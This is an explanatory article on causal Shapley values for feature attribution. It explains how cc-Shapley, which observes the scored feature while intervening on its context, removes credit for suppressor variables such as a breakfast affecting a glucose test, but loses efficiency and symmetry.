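# Causal Shapley values that intervene on the context: why symmetry and efficiency fail

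## Shapley values, their axioms and the do-operator

A Shapley value is one participant's share of a total that several participants produced together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule behind it in 1953, for games in which players cooperate and then divide the proceeds. In machine learning, the same rule divides a prediction among the model's input variables, or features. Suppose a model estimates one patient's probability of having diabetes at 60 per cent, while its average over all patients is 15 per cent. An attribution method gives each feature, such as blood glucose or body mass index, a positive or negative credit for its part in the total shift of 45 points. People use these credits to check the model for faults or to look for patterns in the data.

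Dividing credit among features is difficult because they overlap and interact. A blood glucose reading and a long-run average of blood sugar carry much of the same information, so each adds a lot on its own but little once the other is known. Shapley's rule deals with this by averaging a feature's contribution over every set of other features that could already be known. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) still observe the feature being scored, but they set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Their version loses some of the properties that led people to choose Shapley's rule.

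### Value functions and the two forms of the Shapley value

A value function v assigns a number, v(S), to every set S of players or features, including the empty set and the full set. Game theorists interpret v(S) as what the members of S can secure without anyone else. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses a market in gloves as an example. Each trader owns one glove, a pair sells for a dollar, and an unpaired glove is worthless. If one trader, R, owns a right glove and two others, A and B, own left gloves, then v(S) is 1 when S contains R and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise.

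The marginal contribution of player j to a set S is v(S with j) − v(S), and S is the context of that contribution. To get from marginal contributions to shares, Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, has the players enter a room one at a time in random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds on entering:

φ(j) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orderings, of v(P with j) − v(P)

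Here n is the number of players and P is the set of players who come before j in the ordering. In the glove market, R adds a dollar except when it enters first, so R adds a dollar in four of the six orderings and gets 2/3. A adds a dollar only in the ordering R, A, B, so it gets 1/6. B also gets 1/6.

Many orderings put the same set in front of j. Collecting them turns the average over orderings into a weighted sum over contexts:

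φ(j) = the sum, over all sets S without j, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The weight is the chance that the players ahead of j in a random ordering are exactly the members of S. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways ahead of j and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)! ways behind, so the weight is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. With three players, the empty context has weight 1/3, each context of one player 1/6, and the context of two players 1/3. R adds nothing to the empty context and a dollar to each of the others, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3 again. Each player's weights sum to 1, and the contexts of each size, from 0 to n − 1, have a total weight of 1/n.

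### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley did not start from the formula. He started from conditions that a fair division should meet, which modern accounts usually list as four:

- Efficiency: the credits of all features sum to v(all features) − v(empty set).
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
- Null player: if v(S with j) = v(S) for every S without j, then φ(j) = 0.
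- Linearity: for any value functions u and v and any numbers a and b, the credits under au + bv equal a times the credits under u plus b times the credits under v.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the average above is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms. His own later summary lists only symmetry, efficiency and additivity because, as Hart notes, he included the null player condition in efficiency. The proof starts with a game in which v(S) is 1 when S contains every member of a set T of players and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Every game with v(empty set) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes the division for all of them. In a prediction problem, v(empty set) is usually a nonzero average prediction, but subtracting it from every v(S)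 changes no marginal contribution.

For a prediction, efficiency means that the features' credits add up to the total shift. Symmetry means that two equally informative features get equal credit. The Shapley value is the unique rule only under the full set of axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) counts three axioms and notes that, for any two of them, another rule satisfies both but fails the third. Anyone who gives up an axiom therefore loses the uniqueness argument and needs another reason to prefer one rule over the others.

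Efficiency comes from a simple cancellation. With features 1 and 2, entering in that order, the two contributions are

[v({1}) − v(empty)] + [v({1,2}) − v({1})] = v({1,2}) − v(empty)

The term v({1}) cancels when the two features' contributions are added. Suppose glucose alone raises the diabetes prediction from 15 to 40 per cent, and adding body mass index then raises it to 60. The contributions are 25 points for glucose and 20 for body mass index. In the reverse order, body mass index raises the prediction from 15 to 25 per cent and glucose raises it from 25 to 60, so their contributions are 10 and 35 points. Averaging over the two orders gives glucose 30 points and body mass index 15. The contributions sum to 45 points in each order and in the average.

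Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that the sum telescopes for every ordering, so any weighted average over orderings satisfies efficiency, even if the weights are unequal. Telescoping does require each step to start from the number where the previous step ended. A value function guarantees this, because a value such as v({1}) depends only on which features are in the set, not on which one arrived last.

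### The axioms do not choose the value function

In the glove market, the rules of trade determine v. A prediction model has no such rules and needs all its inputs to produce an output, so someone has to decide what number stands for "the prediction from the features in S alone". In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) catalogued several ways to choose this number. They concluded that the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which division to use, because each choice yields its own unique division and these divisions disagree. Three of the options matter most for causal questions.

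One way to define the value v(S) of a feature set S is to observe the context. Then v(S) = E[Y | S], the average of the target Y among cases that share the observed values of the features in S. This average is also the best prediction of Y from S under squared error, so one can estimate it by training a model on S alone. If a fixed model's output replaces Y, the results are called conditional Shapley values.

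Another option is to keep the features in S at their actual values and fill in the rest with random draws from the data, ignoring how the missing features depend on those in S. This method gives marginal Shapley values. The remaining option is to set the features in S by intervention, which requires the causal notation introduced below.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which the attributions depend on whether we condition on the known features or draw the others from their marginal distribution. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with even odds, and the model returns the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. At (1, 1), the prediction differs from its mean by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and this is the total to divide between the features. If we condition, X2 = 1 implies X1 = 1, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature gets 1/4.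 With marginal draws, X1 is drawn without regard to X2, so v({2}) = 1/2, the first feature gets the whole 1/2 and the second gets zero. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms. The null player axiom applies to v, not to f, so the unused feature X2 is a null player only with marginal draws.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

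Symmetry of f likewise does not guarantee symmetry of v. For example, let f = X1 + X2, where the features are independent and each equals 1 or 2, with X1 = 2 with probability p and X2 = 2 with probability q. At the input (2, 2), the credits are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ when p ≠ q, even though f is symmetric in its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi counted this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues replied that the value further from its mean contributes more to the deviation from the average, and that v is not symmetric here. Their reply seems right, and it means that an appeal to symmetry is meaningful only once v is specified.

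People still disagree about the best default. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal draws because they think an explanation of an algorithm should not credit inputs the algorithm does not use. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object that such draws combine incompatible features, such as "husband" and "never married", and so test the model on inputs that will never occur. Two papers from February 2026 also disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal version dominant and says the most common software uses it, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

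Stating the question explicitly resolves much of this dispute. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant: the model's output never changes with it, it is statistically independent of the target, it adds no information about the target once all other features are known, or intervening on it does not change the target's distribution. A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another, so a credit of zero means little without knowing which sense the value function tracks.

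### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an independent noise term for each, and one equation per variable that computes it from its direct causes and its noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Requiring the noise terms to be independent is a substantial assumption because it rules out hidden common causes.

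Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, a sprinkler runs on half of all mornings independently of the rain, and the lawn is wet whenever either has happened. The graph is rain → wet lawn ← sprinkler. Finding the lawn wet is evidence of rain and should raise its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If we soak the lawn with a bucket instead, we learn nothing about the weather, so the probability of rain stays at 1/2.

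Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses this difference. Observing X = x restricts attention to the cases in which X happened to equal x. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which deletes every arrow into X and leaves all other equations unchanged. In the toy model, E[rain | wet] = 2/3 and E[rain | do(wet)] = 1/2.

This supplies the missing value function, v(S) = E[Y | do(S)], the basis of do-Shapley values, with a model's output in place of Y if the output is what needs explaining. In the example of the two equal features, the data cannot determine the answer, because it depends on which feature causes the other:

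| How v treats the features in S | v({2}) | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Fixed, with the rest drawn from the marginal distribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Set by do, where X1 causes X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Set by do, where X2 causes X1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The graph also shows which variables carry information about each other. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, regardless of the arrows' directions, and a variable in the middle of a path can play one of three roles. Heskes and colleagues give examples of two. Season affects temperature, which affects bike rentals, so temperature is the middle of a chain. Season also affects hotel occupancy, so season is the middle of a fork between temperature and hotel occupancy. In both cases the ends of the path are statistically related, and observing the middle variable removes the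 relation along that path. For example, among days in the same season, warmer days don't tend to have fuller hotels.

A collider, the middle node in → C ←, behaves the other way round. Rain and the sprinkler don't influence each other, but observing that the lawn is wet makes them dependent. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler stayed off, it must have rained. If the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain is 1/2. Wetting the lawn with a bucket doesn't create this dependence, because do(wet) deletes both arrows into the collider.

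In general, a set Z of observed variables blocks a path if Z contains a chain or fork variable on the path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants (its direct and indirect effects). Observing muddy footprints from the wet lawn would therefore also open the path between rain and sprinkler. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z.

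How often colliders cause trouble depends on the direction of the prediction task. Schölkopf, Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that models do not always predict effects from causes. Forecasting bike rentals from the temperature is causal, while diagnosing flu from a fever is anti-causal because the target (flu) produces the feature (fever). Many tasks mix the two, as when a doctor uses both risk factors and test results. A test result can then easily be a collider between the disease and something else that affects the reading.

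In a purely anti-causal task, where the target causes the features, intervening on a feature does not change the target. For example, cooling a feverish patient with ice does not cure the flu, even if the fever helped diagnose it. But a model's output is always an effect of its inputs, even in an anti-causal task. Replacing the target Y with the model's output can therefore change a feature's credit from zero to a large value without any change in the data.

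## Observing the feature and intervening on its context

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley to fix a fault that appears even with only two features. Their example is a blood test with a small error.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but didn't. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast, C, raises the reading, and so does diabetes:

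G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

U is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In this invented population, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. C is independent of Y and normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25. The graph is C → G ← Y, so G is a collider.

Knowing only what someone ate for breakfast therefore tells a doctor nothing about diabetes. Yet observational Shapley values tend to give C negative credit when the intake is high and positive credit when it is low. Consider a patient with a reading of 140 after an intake of 100. The equation and the three distributions give these probabilities:

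| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| C = 100 | 0.15 |
| G = 140 | 0.61 |
| C = 100 and G = 140 | 0.02 |

On its own, a reading of 140 is suspicious, because the average is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. After a breakfast this large the two averages are 125 and 165. Since diabetes is also fairly rare, the reading now points to a healthy patient who has eaten a lot. With two features, the empty context and the context of one feature each have weight 1/2, so the credits are

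credit of C = 1/2 × (0.15 − 0.15) + 1/2 × (0.02 − 0.61) ≈ −0.30

credit of G = 1/2 × (0.61 − 0.15) + 1/2 × (0.02 − 0.15) ≈ 0.17

A patient with the same reading after an intake of only 20 would get a credit of about +0.19 for C. Someone looking at a chart of these credits could easily conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

All four probabilities are correct, and a doctor who learns about the breakfast should become less worried about the reading. But all of C's credit comes from the context in which G is already known. C helps the doctor interpret G, but on the chart this looks like a relation between C and diabetes. A feature that lowered the risk of diabetes would also get negative credit at high values, so a reader can't tell the two situations apart from the chart alone. Martin and Haufe could tell them apart only because they knew the causal graph.

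Statisticians call a feature like C a suppressor because it lets a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Observing G makes C and Y dependent, an effect called collider bias. Older definitions of suppression partly contradict each other, and some make sense only for linear models. Martin and Haufe therefore define a suppressor by the graph, as a feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. Under this definition, a suppressor may also carry information about the target on its own, though C does not.

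### Suppression in earlier work

Suppressors complicated the interpretation of linear models well before Shapley values became popular in machine learning. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagined two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, x1 = s + d, and the second only the heartbeat, x2 = d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly. The best linear model therefore gives the channels equally large weights, 1 and −1, even though the second contains none of the signal.

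The useless channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second has 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

The same thing can happen with medical data. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the sex-specific baseline. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model's output may wrongly infer that sex is related to the disease. Wilming and colleagues also built artificial images in which they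 knew which pixels were statistically related to the class. Most of the attribution methods they tested could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the underlying requirement the statistical association property: a method may give feature X_j non-zero credit only if X_j and the target Y are statistically dependent. They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for most of the purposes for which people want explanations. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, for example, it may be using sex to predict performance at work or removing the effect of sex from some other feature. An auditor would react very differently to these two cases, but an attribution without the property cannot distinguish them.

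Shapley values lack the property in their usual forms. The clearest demonstration comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, who derived exact credits for a small classification problem. The target Y is 1 or −1 with even odds. Feature X1 equals Y plus noise, and X2 consists only of noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in X1. If s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two noises and α is a positive scaling constant, the best linear model is f(x) = α[x1 − c(s1/s2)x2]. The conditional Shapley value of the suppressor X2 is then

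φ(2) = (α/2) × [c² h(x1) − c(s1/s2)x2]

where h(x1) is the expected noise in X1 given the value of X1. Observing X2 alone does not change the expected output. As with the breakfast, the whole credit therefore comes from the context in which the informative feature is already known, which is why x1 appears in the formula for X2's credit. The credit disappears for every input only if c = 0.

Marginal draws also give X2 a credit, −αc(s1/s2)x2, that is non-zero whenever the two noises correlate. Wilming and colleagues did find one Shapley variant that gives the suppressor exactly zero. It divides up R², the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for, and reuses the full model's weights for every subset of features. Training a new model for each subset gives the suppressor credit again. Martin and Haufe therefore regard the zero as a product of this particular example and approximation.

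### Scoring one feature at a time

If the trouble comes from looking at a feature alongside other observed features, an obvious remedy is to look at each feature alone and score it by

E[Y | X_j] − E[Y]

This is the empty-context term of the observational Shapley value. It is zero whenever X_j and Y are independent, so it satisfies the statistical association property, and it gives the breakfast no credit. Haufe and colleagues applied much the same idea to linear models by replacing each feature's weight with its covariance with the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure brain signal s, which has zero covariance with the heartbeat channel.

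One-feature scores fail when features matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the example doesn't quite work because X1 has a non-zero score by itself. The product has an average of 1/4, and learning that X1 = 1 raises its expected value to 1/2.

One-feature scores can miss an interaction entirely, as exclusive-or (XOR) shows. Let X1 and X2 be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Then E[Y] = 1/2. If X1 = 1, Y depends on X2, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so E[Y | X1 = 1] is still 1/2. The same holds for X1 = 0 and for both values of X2. Every one-feature score is therefore zero, even though the two features together determine Y. The observational Shapley value does reflect the interaction. At X1 = 1, X2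 = 0, observing X1 first leaves the expected value at 1/2, but observing it when X2 is already known raises the expected value from 1/2 to 1. The same is true of X2, so each feature gets 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A compromise is to score features one at a time, but only among cases similar to the one at hand. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) do this with a method called PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It approximates the model by a linear function near the case at hand, then measures how each feature varies with that function's output in the neighbourhood. They tried it on a continuous version of XOR, in which y is the sign of s1 × s2 and the features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The feature x3 is a suppressor that helps to recover s1 and s2. Their derivation gives x3 exactly zero credit, while x1 and x2 generally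 keep some.

But that derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Among cases very close to a given point, the features are almost uncorrelated, and the suppressor is given credit again. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood narrow enough for the linear approximation to be good but wide enough to show how the features vary together. Martin and Haufe avoid this trade-off by keeping all of Shapley's contexts and changing how the context enters the calculation.

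### The definition of the cc-Shapley value

The cc-Shapley value of feature j is

φcc(j) = the sum, over all sets S without j, of w(S) × {E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]}

where w(S) is the usual Shapley weight of the context S. The second expectation, E[Y | do(S)], is the average of the target after someone sets every feature in S to its value in the case at hand.

The first expectation, E[Y | X_j, do(S)], is the average of Y over the same altered population, restricted to the cases where X_j has its observed value after the intervention on the context. The difference between the two expectations is how much observing X_j changes the expected value of Y once we have fixed the context. When S is empty, there is no intervention, and the difference reduces to the one-feature score E[Y | X_j] − E[Y].

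For the patient with C = 100 and G = 140, the breakfast's term for the empty context is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, as before. The other term now measures how much observing the breakfast changes the expected value of Y once someone has forced the patient's glucose to 140, say with an infusion of sugar. The infusion explains the high glucose, so a large breakfast is no longer evidence against diabetes. The term is E[Y | C = 100, do(G = 140)] − E[Y | do(G = 140)] = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, and C gets no credit.

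The credit of G stays at 0.17. No arrow enters C, so setting the breakfast to 100 has the same consequences for G and Y as finding that the patient ate 100. Knowing the breakfast still changes how much a reading of 140 means to the doctor, but this now affects only the credit of the reading. The remaining credit of 0.17 differs from the total shift of −0.13, so efficiency fails.

The method depends on observing the scored feature while intervening on its context. If it also intervened on G, glucose would lose its credit too, because changing someone's glucose reading does not give them diabetes or cure it. If it observed the context, the breakfast would regain its misleading credit.

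Because cc-Shapley observes the scored feature, its values also do not measure the effect of changing that feature. A high reading gets positive credit because it is evidence of diabetes, but lowering the reading would not help the patient. Similarly, hotel occupancy would get credit through the empty context for predicting bike rentals, since both depend on the season. Cc-Shapley removes associations created by observing colliders in the context, but keeps ordinary associations between a feature and the target even when they are not causal.

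### Why setting the context cannot open a path

The intervention do(S) deletes every arrow into the features it sets, as in the example of the bucket of water on the lawn, so a feature in the context cannot act as a collider. Setting a descendant of a collider doesn't open a path either, because the descendant's value then carries no information about the collider.

Setting the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path, just as observing it does. If a context feature K lies in the middle of a chain X_j → K → Y, setting K removes the first arrow and so breaks the path. If K is the middle of a fork X_j ← K → Y, both arrows remain, but K no longer varies and cannot make X_j and Y vary together. The following table summarises the possibilities for a single context feature K:

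| Position of K relative to a path between X_j and Y | Observing K | Setting K |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a chain or fork on the path | Blocks the path | Blocks the path |
| Collider on the path | Can open the path | Leaves no open path |
| Descendant of a collider on the path | Can open the path | Leaves the path blocked |
| None of these | No effect | No effect |

Martin and Haufe use this to prove a version of the statistical association property. Suppose every path between X_j and Y is blocked when nobody observes anything else. Then X_j adds nothing to any context, and its cc-Shapley value is zero. The proof has four steps:

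1. With no observations, only a collider can block a path. Every path between X_j and Y must therefore contain at least one collider.
2. The operation do(S) deletes arrows and adds none. Any path that survives has all its original arrows, including both arrows into its collider.
3. The features in S are now constants, and nobody observes the surviving colliders or their descendants. These colliders still block their paths, so X_j and Y are independent in the altered population.
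4. Learning X_j therefore does not change the expected value of Y, and E[Y | X_j, do(S)] = E[Y | do(S)]. Every term in the weighted sum is zero, and so is the sum.

The observational Shapley value fails at the third step because it observes the features in S, some of which may be colliders. cc-Shapley observes only the scored feature. If that feature is a collider, as glucose is, observing it connects the context with the target, but the resulting information counts towards the collider's credit, not the suppressor's.

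The proposition is about paths in the graph, while the statistical association property is about independence in the data. Blocked paths imply independence, but the reverse holds only if the graph is faithful, meaning that every independence in the data comes from blocked paths. XOR is not faithful because X1 is independent of Y even though it has an arrow into Y.

In the XOR example, no arrows enter X1 or X2, so setting either one has the same effect as observing it. The cc-Shapley values at X1 = 1, X2 = 0 are therefore 1/4 each, the same as the observational values. Both features get credit although each is independent of the target, which violates the property as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues state it. The property can also fail when a feature affects the target along two routes whose effects cancel exactly, because setting a feature on one route blocks that route and leaves the effect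 of the other uncancelled.

This violation seems desirable, at least for XOR. Any method that gives zero to every feature independent of the target must give zero to both inputs of an XOR, which is why one-feature scores were rejected. The version about paths rules out credit for the breakfast but still allows credit for pure interactions.

### A worked example with yes-or-no values

A simpler version of the blood test makes it possible to check every number by hand. Let Y be 1 with probability 0.2 (diabetes) and let C be 1 with probability 0.5 (a large breakfast), independently of each other. The reading G is high, G = 1, if the patient has diabetes or ate a large breakfast or both, so G = Y OR C. Out of 100 patients, on average:

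- 40 have neither diabetes nor a large breakfast, and their reading is low.
- 40 have no diabetes but ate a large breakfast, and their reading is high.
- 10 have diabetes and ate no large breakfast, and their reading is high.
- 10 have diabetes and ate a large breakfast, and their reading is high.

A high reading occurs in 60 patients, of whom 20 have diabetes, so E[Y | G = 1] = 1/3. Among the 50 with a high reading and a large breakfast, 10 have diabetes, which gives 1/5. All 10 patients with a high reading and no large breakfast have diabetes. The table lists the expected value of Y for each combination of observing and setting:

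| What someone observes or sets | C = 1, G = 1 | C = 0, G = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Observes C | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Observes G | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Observes C and G | 1/5 | 1 |
| Sets C | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Sets G | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Observes C, sets G | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Observes G, sets C | 1/5 | 1 |

The last two rows show the difference between the two kinds of context. If someone sets G to 1 regardless of the patient's condition, every patient has a high reading, and knowing that a patient did not eat a large breakfast gives no information about diabetes. If someone instead prevents the patient from eating a large breakfast, the reading equals Y, and a high reading proves that the patient has diabetes.

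The credits follow directly. In each calculation, the first bracket is the empty context and the second is the context of the other feature:

| Case and feature | Observational Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1, G = 1: credit of C | 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1/5 − 1/3) = −1/15 | 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) = 0 |
| C = 1, G = 1: credit of G | 1/2 (1/3 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) = 1/15 | 1/2 (1/3 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) = 1/15 |
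| C = 0, G = 1: credit of C | 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1 − 1/3) = 1/3 | 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1/5 − 1/5) = 0 |
| C = 0, G = 1: credit of G | 1/2 (1/3 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1 − 1/5) = 7/15 | 1/2 (1/3 − 1/5) + 1/2 (1 − 1/5) = 7/15 |

When C = 1 and G = 1, the total shift is 1/5 − 1/5 = 0, because the large breakfast fully accounts for the high reading and leaves the probability at its original value. Observational Shapley values assign 1/15 to the reading and −1/15 to the breakfast. When C = 0 and G = 1, the total shift is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and the observational method assigns a value of 1/3 to the absence of a large breakfast. In the only other possible case, C = 0 and G = 0, the two methods agree: C gets zero and G gets the total shift of −1/5.

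Martin and Haufe write that information about the suppressor now counts towards the importance of the feature it suppresses. This is true of G's credit in the second case, where the context C = 0 contributes 2/5 of its 7/15. But G's observational credit already included the same contribution. Cc-Shapley therefore removes C's 1/3 rather than transferring it to G, so the credits sum to 7/15 instead of 0.8.

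### Scoring the target instead of a model's output

The calculations so far divide the target Y and involve no trained model. An expectation such as E[Y | C, G] is the best possible prediction of Y given C and G, not the prediction of any particular model. Martin and Haufe say that one could replace Y with a model's output, but they prefer Y because it brings in the process that generated the data and leaves out the peculiarities of individual models.

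The choice matters a lot for suppressors, because the graph for a model's output has an arrow directly from the breakfast to the prediction. That path contains no collider, so the proof above does not apply.

In the yes-or-no example, applying the cc-Shapley formula to the model's output restores credit for C, a feature that has no relation to diabetes. The best model, f(C, G) = E[Y | C, G], returns 1/5 for C = 1, G = 1 and 1 for C = 0, G = 1. After someone sets G to 1, half of the patients still have C = 0, so the average output is 3/5. Observing C = 0 raises it to 1, a difference of 2/5. This difference has a weight of 1/2 and the empty context contributes nothing, so C gets a credit of +1/5 when C = 0, and −1/5 when C = 1.

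Whether this credit is misleading depends on what it is supposed to explain. The model returns different numbers for patients with the same reading but different breakfasts, and an explanation of how the model works should include this. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen also aim to explain the model. Their method, PatternLocal, relates the features to the approximated model's output rather than to the true label, because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". Stefan Haufe is an author of both papers, so the two choices probably reflect different aims more than a disagreement about suppressors.

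The phrase "the model uses this feature" can be ambiguous. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give an example in which X1 = Y − X2 and X2 is independent of Y. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. If X2 changes in the world, X1 changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. If someone alters only the number entered for X2, the output changes. The model needs X2 as an input to cancel the X2 term in X1, which makes the output independent of X2.

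Scoring Y is the better choice for a researcher who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease. Its drawback for an auditor is that the formula doesn't include the model, so two models trained for the same task get the same cc-Shapley values even if one of them ignores glucose or has learned something false about breakfast. The values can show which features a sound model could use, but the auditor has to test a particular model's output separately to find out whether it uses them.

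## Why the credits no longer add up

In the yes-or-no version of the blood test, a patient with a high reading and no large breakfast has a total shift of 0.8, but the cc-Shapley credits sum to 7/15, or about 0.47. Martin and Haufe note that these credits generally fail efficiency because the two expectations in each term treat the scored feature differently from its context. The size and direction of the gap vary from patient to patient, even under a single causal graph.

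### Where the cancellation stops

Write D_j(S) for the marginal contribution of feature j to context S:

D_j(S) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The sum behind efficiency telescopes only if each step starts where the previous one ended. Suppose the reading G enters first. Its step goes from E[Y] = 1/5 to E[Y | G = 1] = 1/3. The breakfast C enters next, and its step starts from E[Y | do(G = 1)], which is 1/5 again because setting a reading gives no information about the patient. Between the two steps, G changes from observed to set, which lowers the expected value by 2/15, and no feature's credit includes this drop.

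If C enters first, there is no such drop, because observing C and setting it are equivalent. For the patient with C = 0 and G = 1, the two orderings look like this:

| Ordering | First step | Jump between steps | Second step | Total of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then G | 1/5 to 1/5 | none | 1/5 to 1 | 4/5 |
| G, then C | 1/5 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1/5 | 1/5 to 1/5 | 2/15 |

The credits sum to 7/15, the average of 4/5 and 2/15. For the steps to connect, G's step must end at the same value, v({G}), where C's step starts. Observational Shapley values use 1/3 for both the end and the start, and do-Shapley values, which set every feature, use 1/5 for both. Cc-Shapley uses 1/3 for one and 1/5 for the other.

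### A test for a hidden value function

This mismatch doesn't quite prove that cc-Shapley lacks a value function. Some other v, with different numbers for the sets, might still produce the same differences. There is a simple test for this. The contributions come from a value function if and only if

D_i(S) + D_j(S with i) = D_j(S) + D_i(S with j)

for every pair of features i and j and every set S that contains neither. If v exists, both sides equal v(S with i and j) − v(S). Conversely, if the condition holds, one can let v(empty set) = 0 and define v(S) as the total of the contributions as the members of S enter one by one. Any order of entry turns into any other by swapping neighbours, and the condition guarantees that no swap changes the total, so v(S) is well defined. For the patient above, with S empty, one side is 4/5 and the other is 2/15. No value function can produce these contributions.

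Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, compare the condition to a conservative force field such as gravity, where the work done in moving an object depends only on where it starts and ends. Similarly, when marginal contributions come from a value function, their total depends only on the starting and ending sets of features. For cc-Shapley, the total also depends on the order in which features are added.

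One can still average the totals over all orderings. *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards* (Lim, 2022) does this with an arbitrary number attached to each step from one set to the next. Its result uses the value function u, with u(empty set) = 0, whose marginal contributions best fit those numbers by least squares. Lim proves that the average equals u(all features). In the example, the best fit is u({C}) = −1/6, u({G}) = 3/10 and u({C, G}) = 7/15, and each of the four contributions differs from its fitted value by 1/6.

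The cc-Shapley credits therefore add up to the full-set value of some set function, but this is of little use. Learning or setting C alone doesn't change the probability of diabetes, so u({C}) = −1/6 doesn't describe anything about the patient. Efficiency is useful only if the total is a number the reader already cares about, such as the total shift.

### What the credits add up to instead

To find the actual total, let v_do(S) = E[Y | do(S)], the value function of the do-Shapley values. Adding and subtracting v_do(S with j) splits each contribution into two parts:

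D_j(S) = [v_do(S with j) − v_do(S)] + A_j(S)

A_j(S) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(X_j), do(S)]

The bracket is an ordinary marginal contribution, so it telescopes in every ordering. A_j(S) is the difference between observing X_j and setting it to the same value, with the context already set. It measures the non-causal association between X_j and Y in that context, i.e. what X_j reveals about Y beyond its effect on Y. In the example it is also the size of the jump that broke the chain of steps. Averaging over all orderings gives

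sum of all cc-Shapley credits = E[Y | do(all features)] − E[Y] + the sum, over all features j and all sets S without j, of w(S) × A_j(S)

where w(S) is again the Shapley weight.

We can call the difference E[Y | do(all features)] − E[Y] the interventional shift. It is how much the average of Y would change if someone set every feature to its value in the case at hand. Do-Shapley values add up to exactly this amount. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) call this property perfect assignment in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*.

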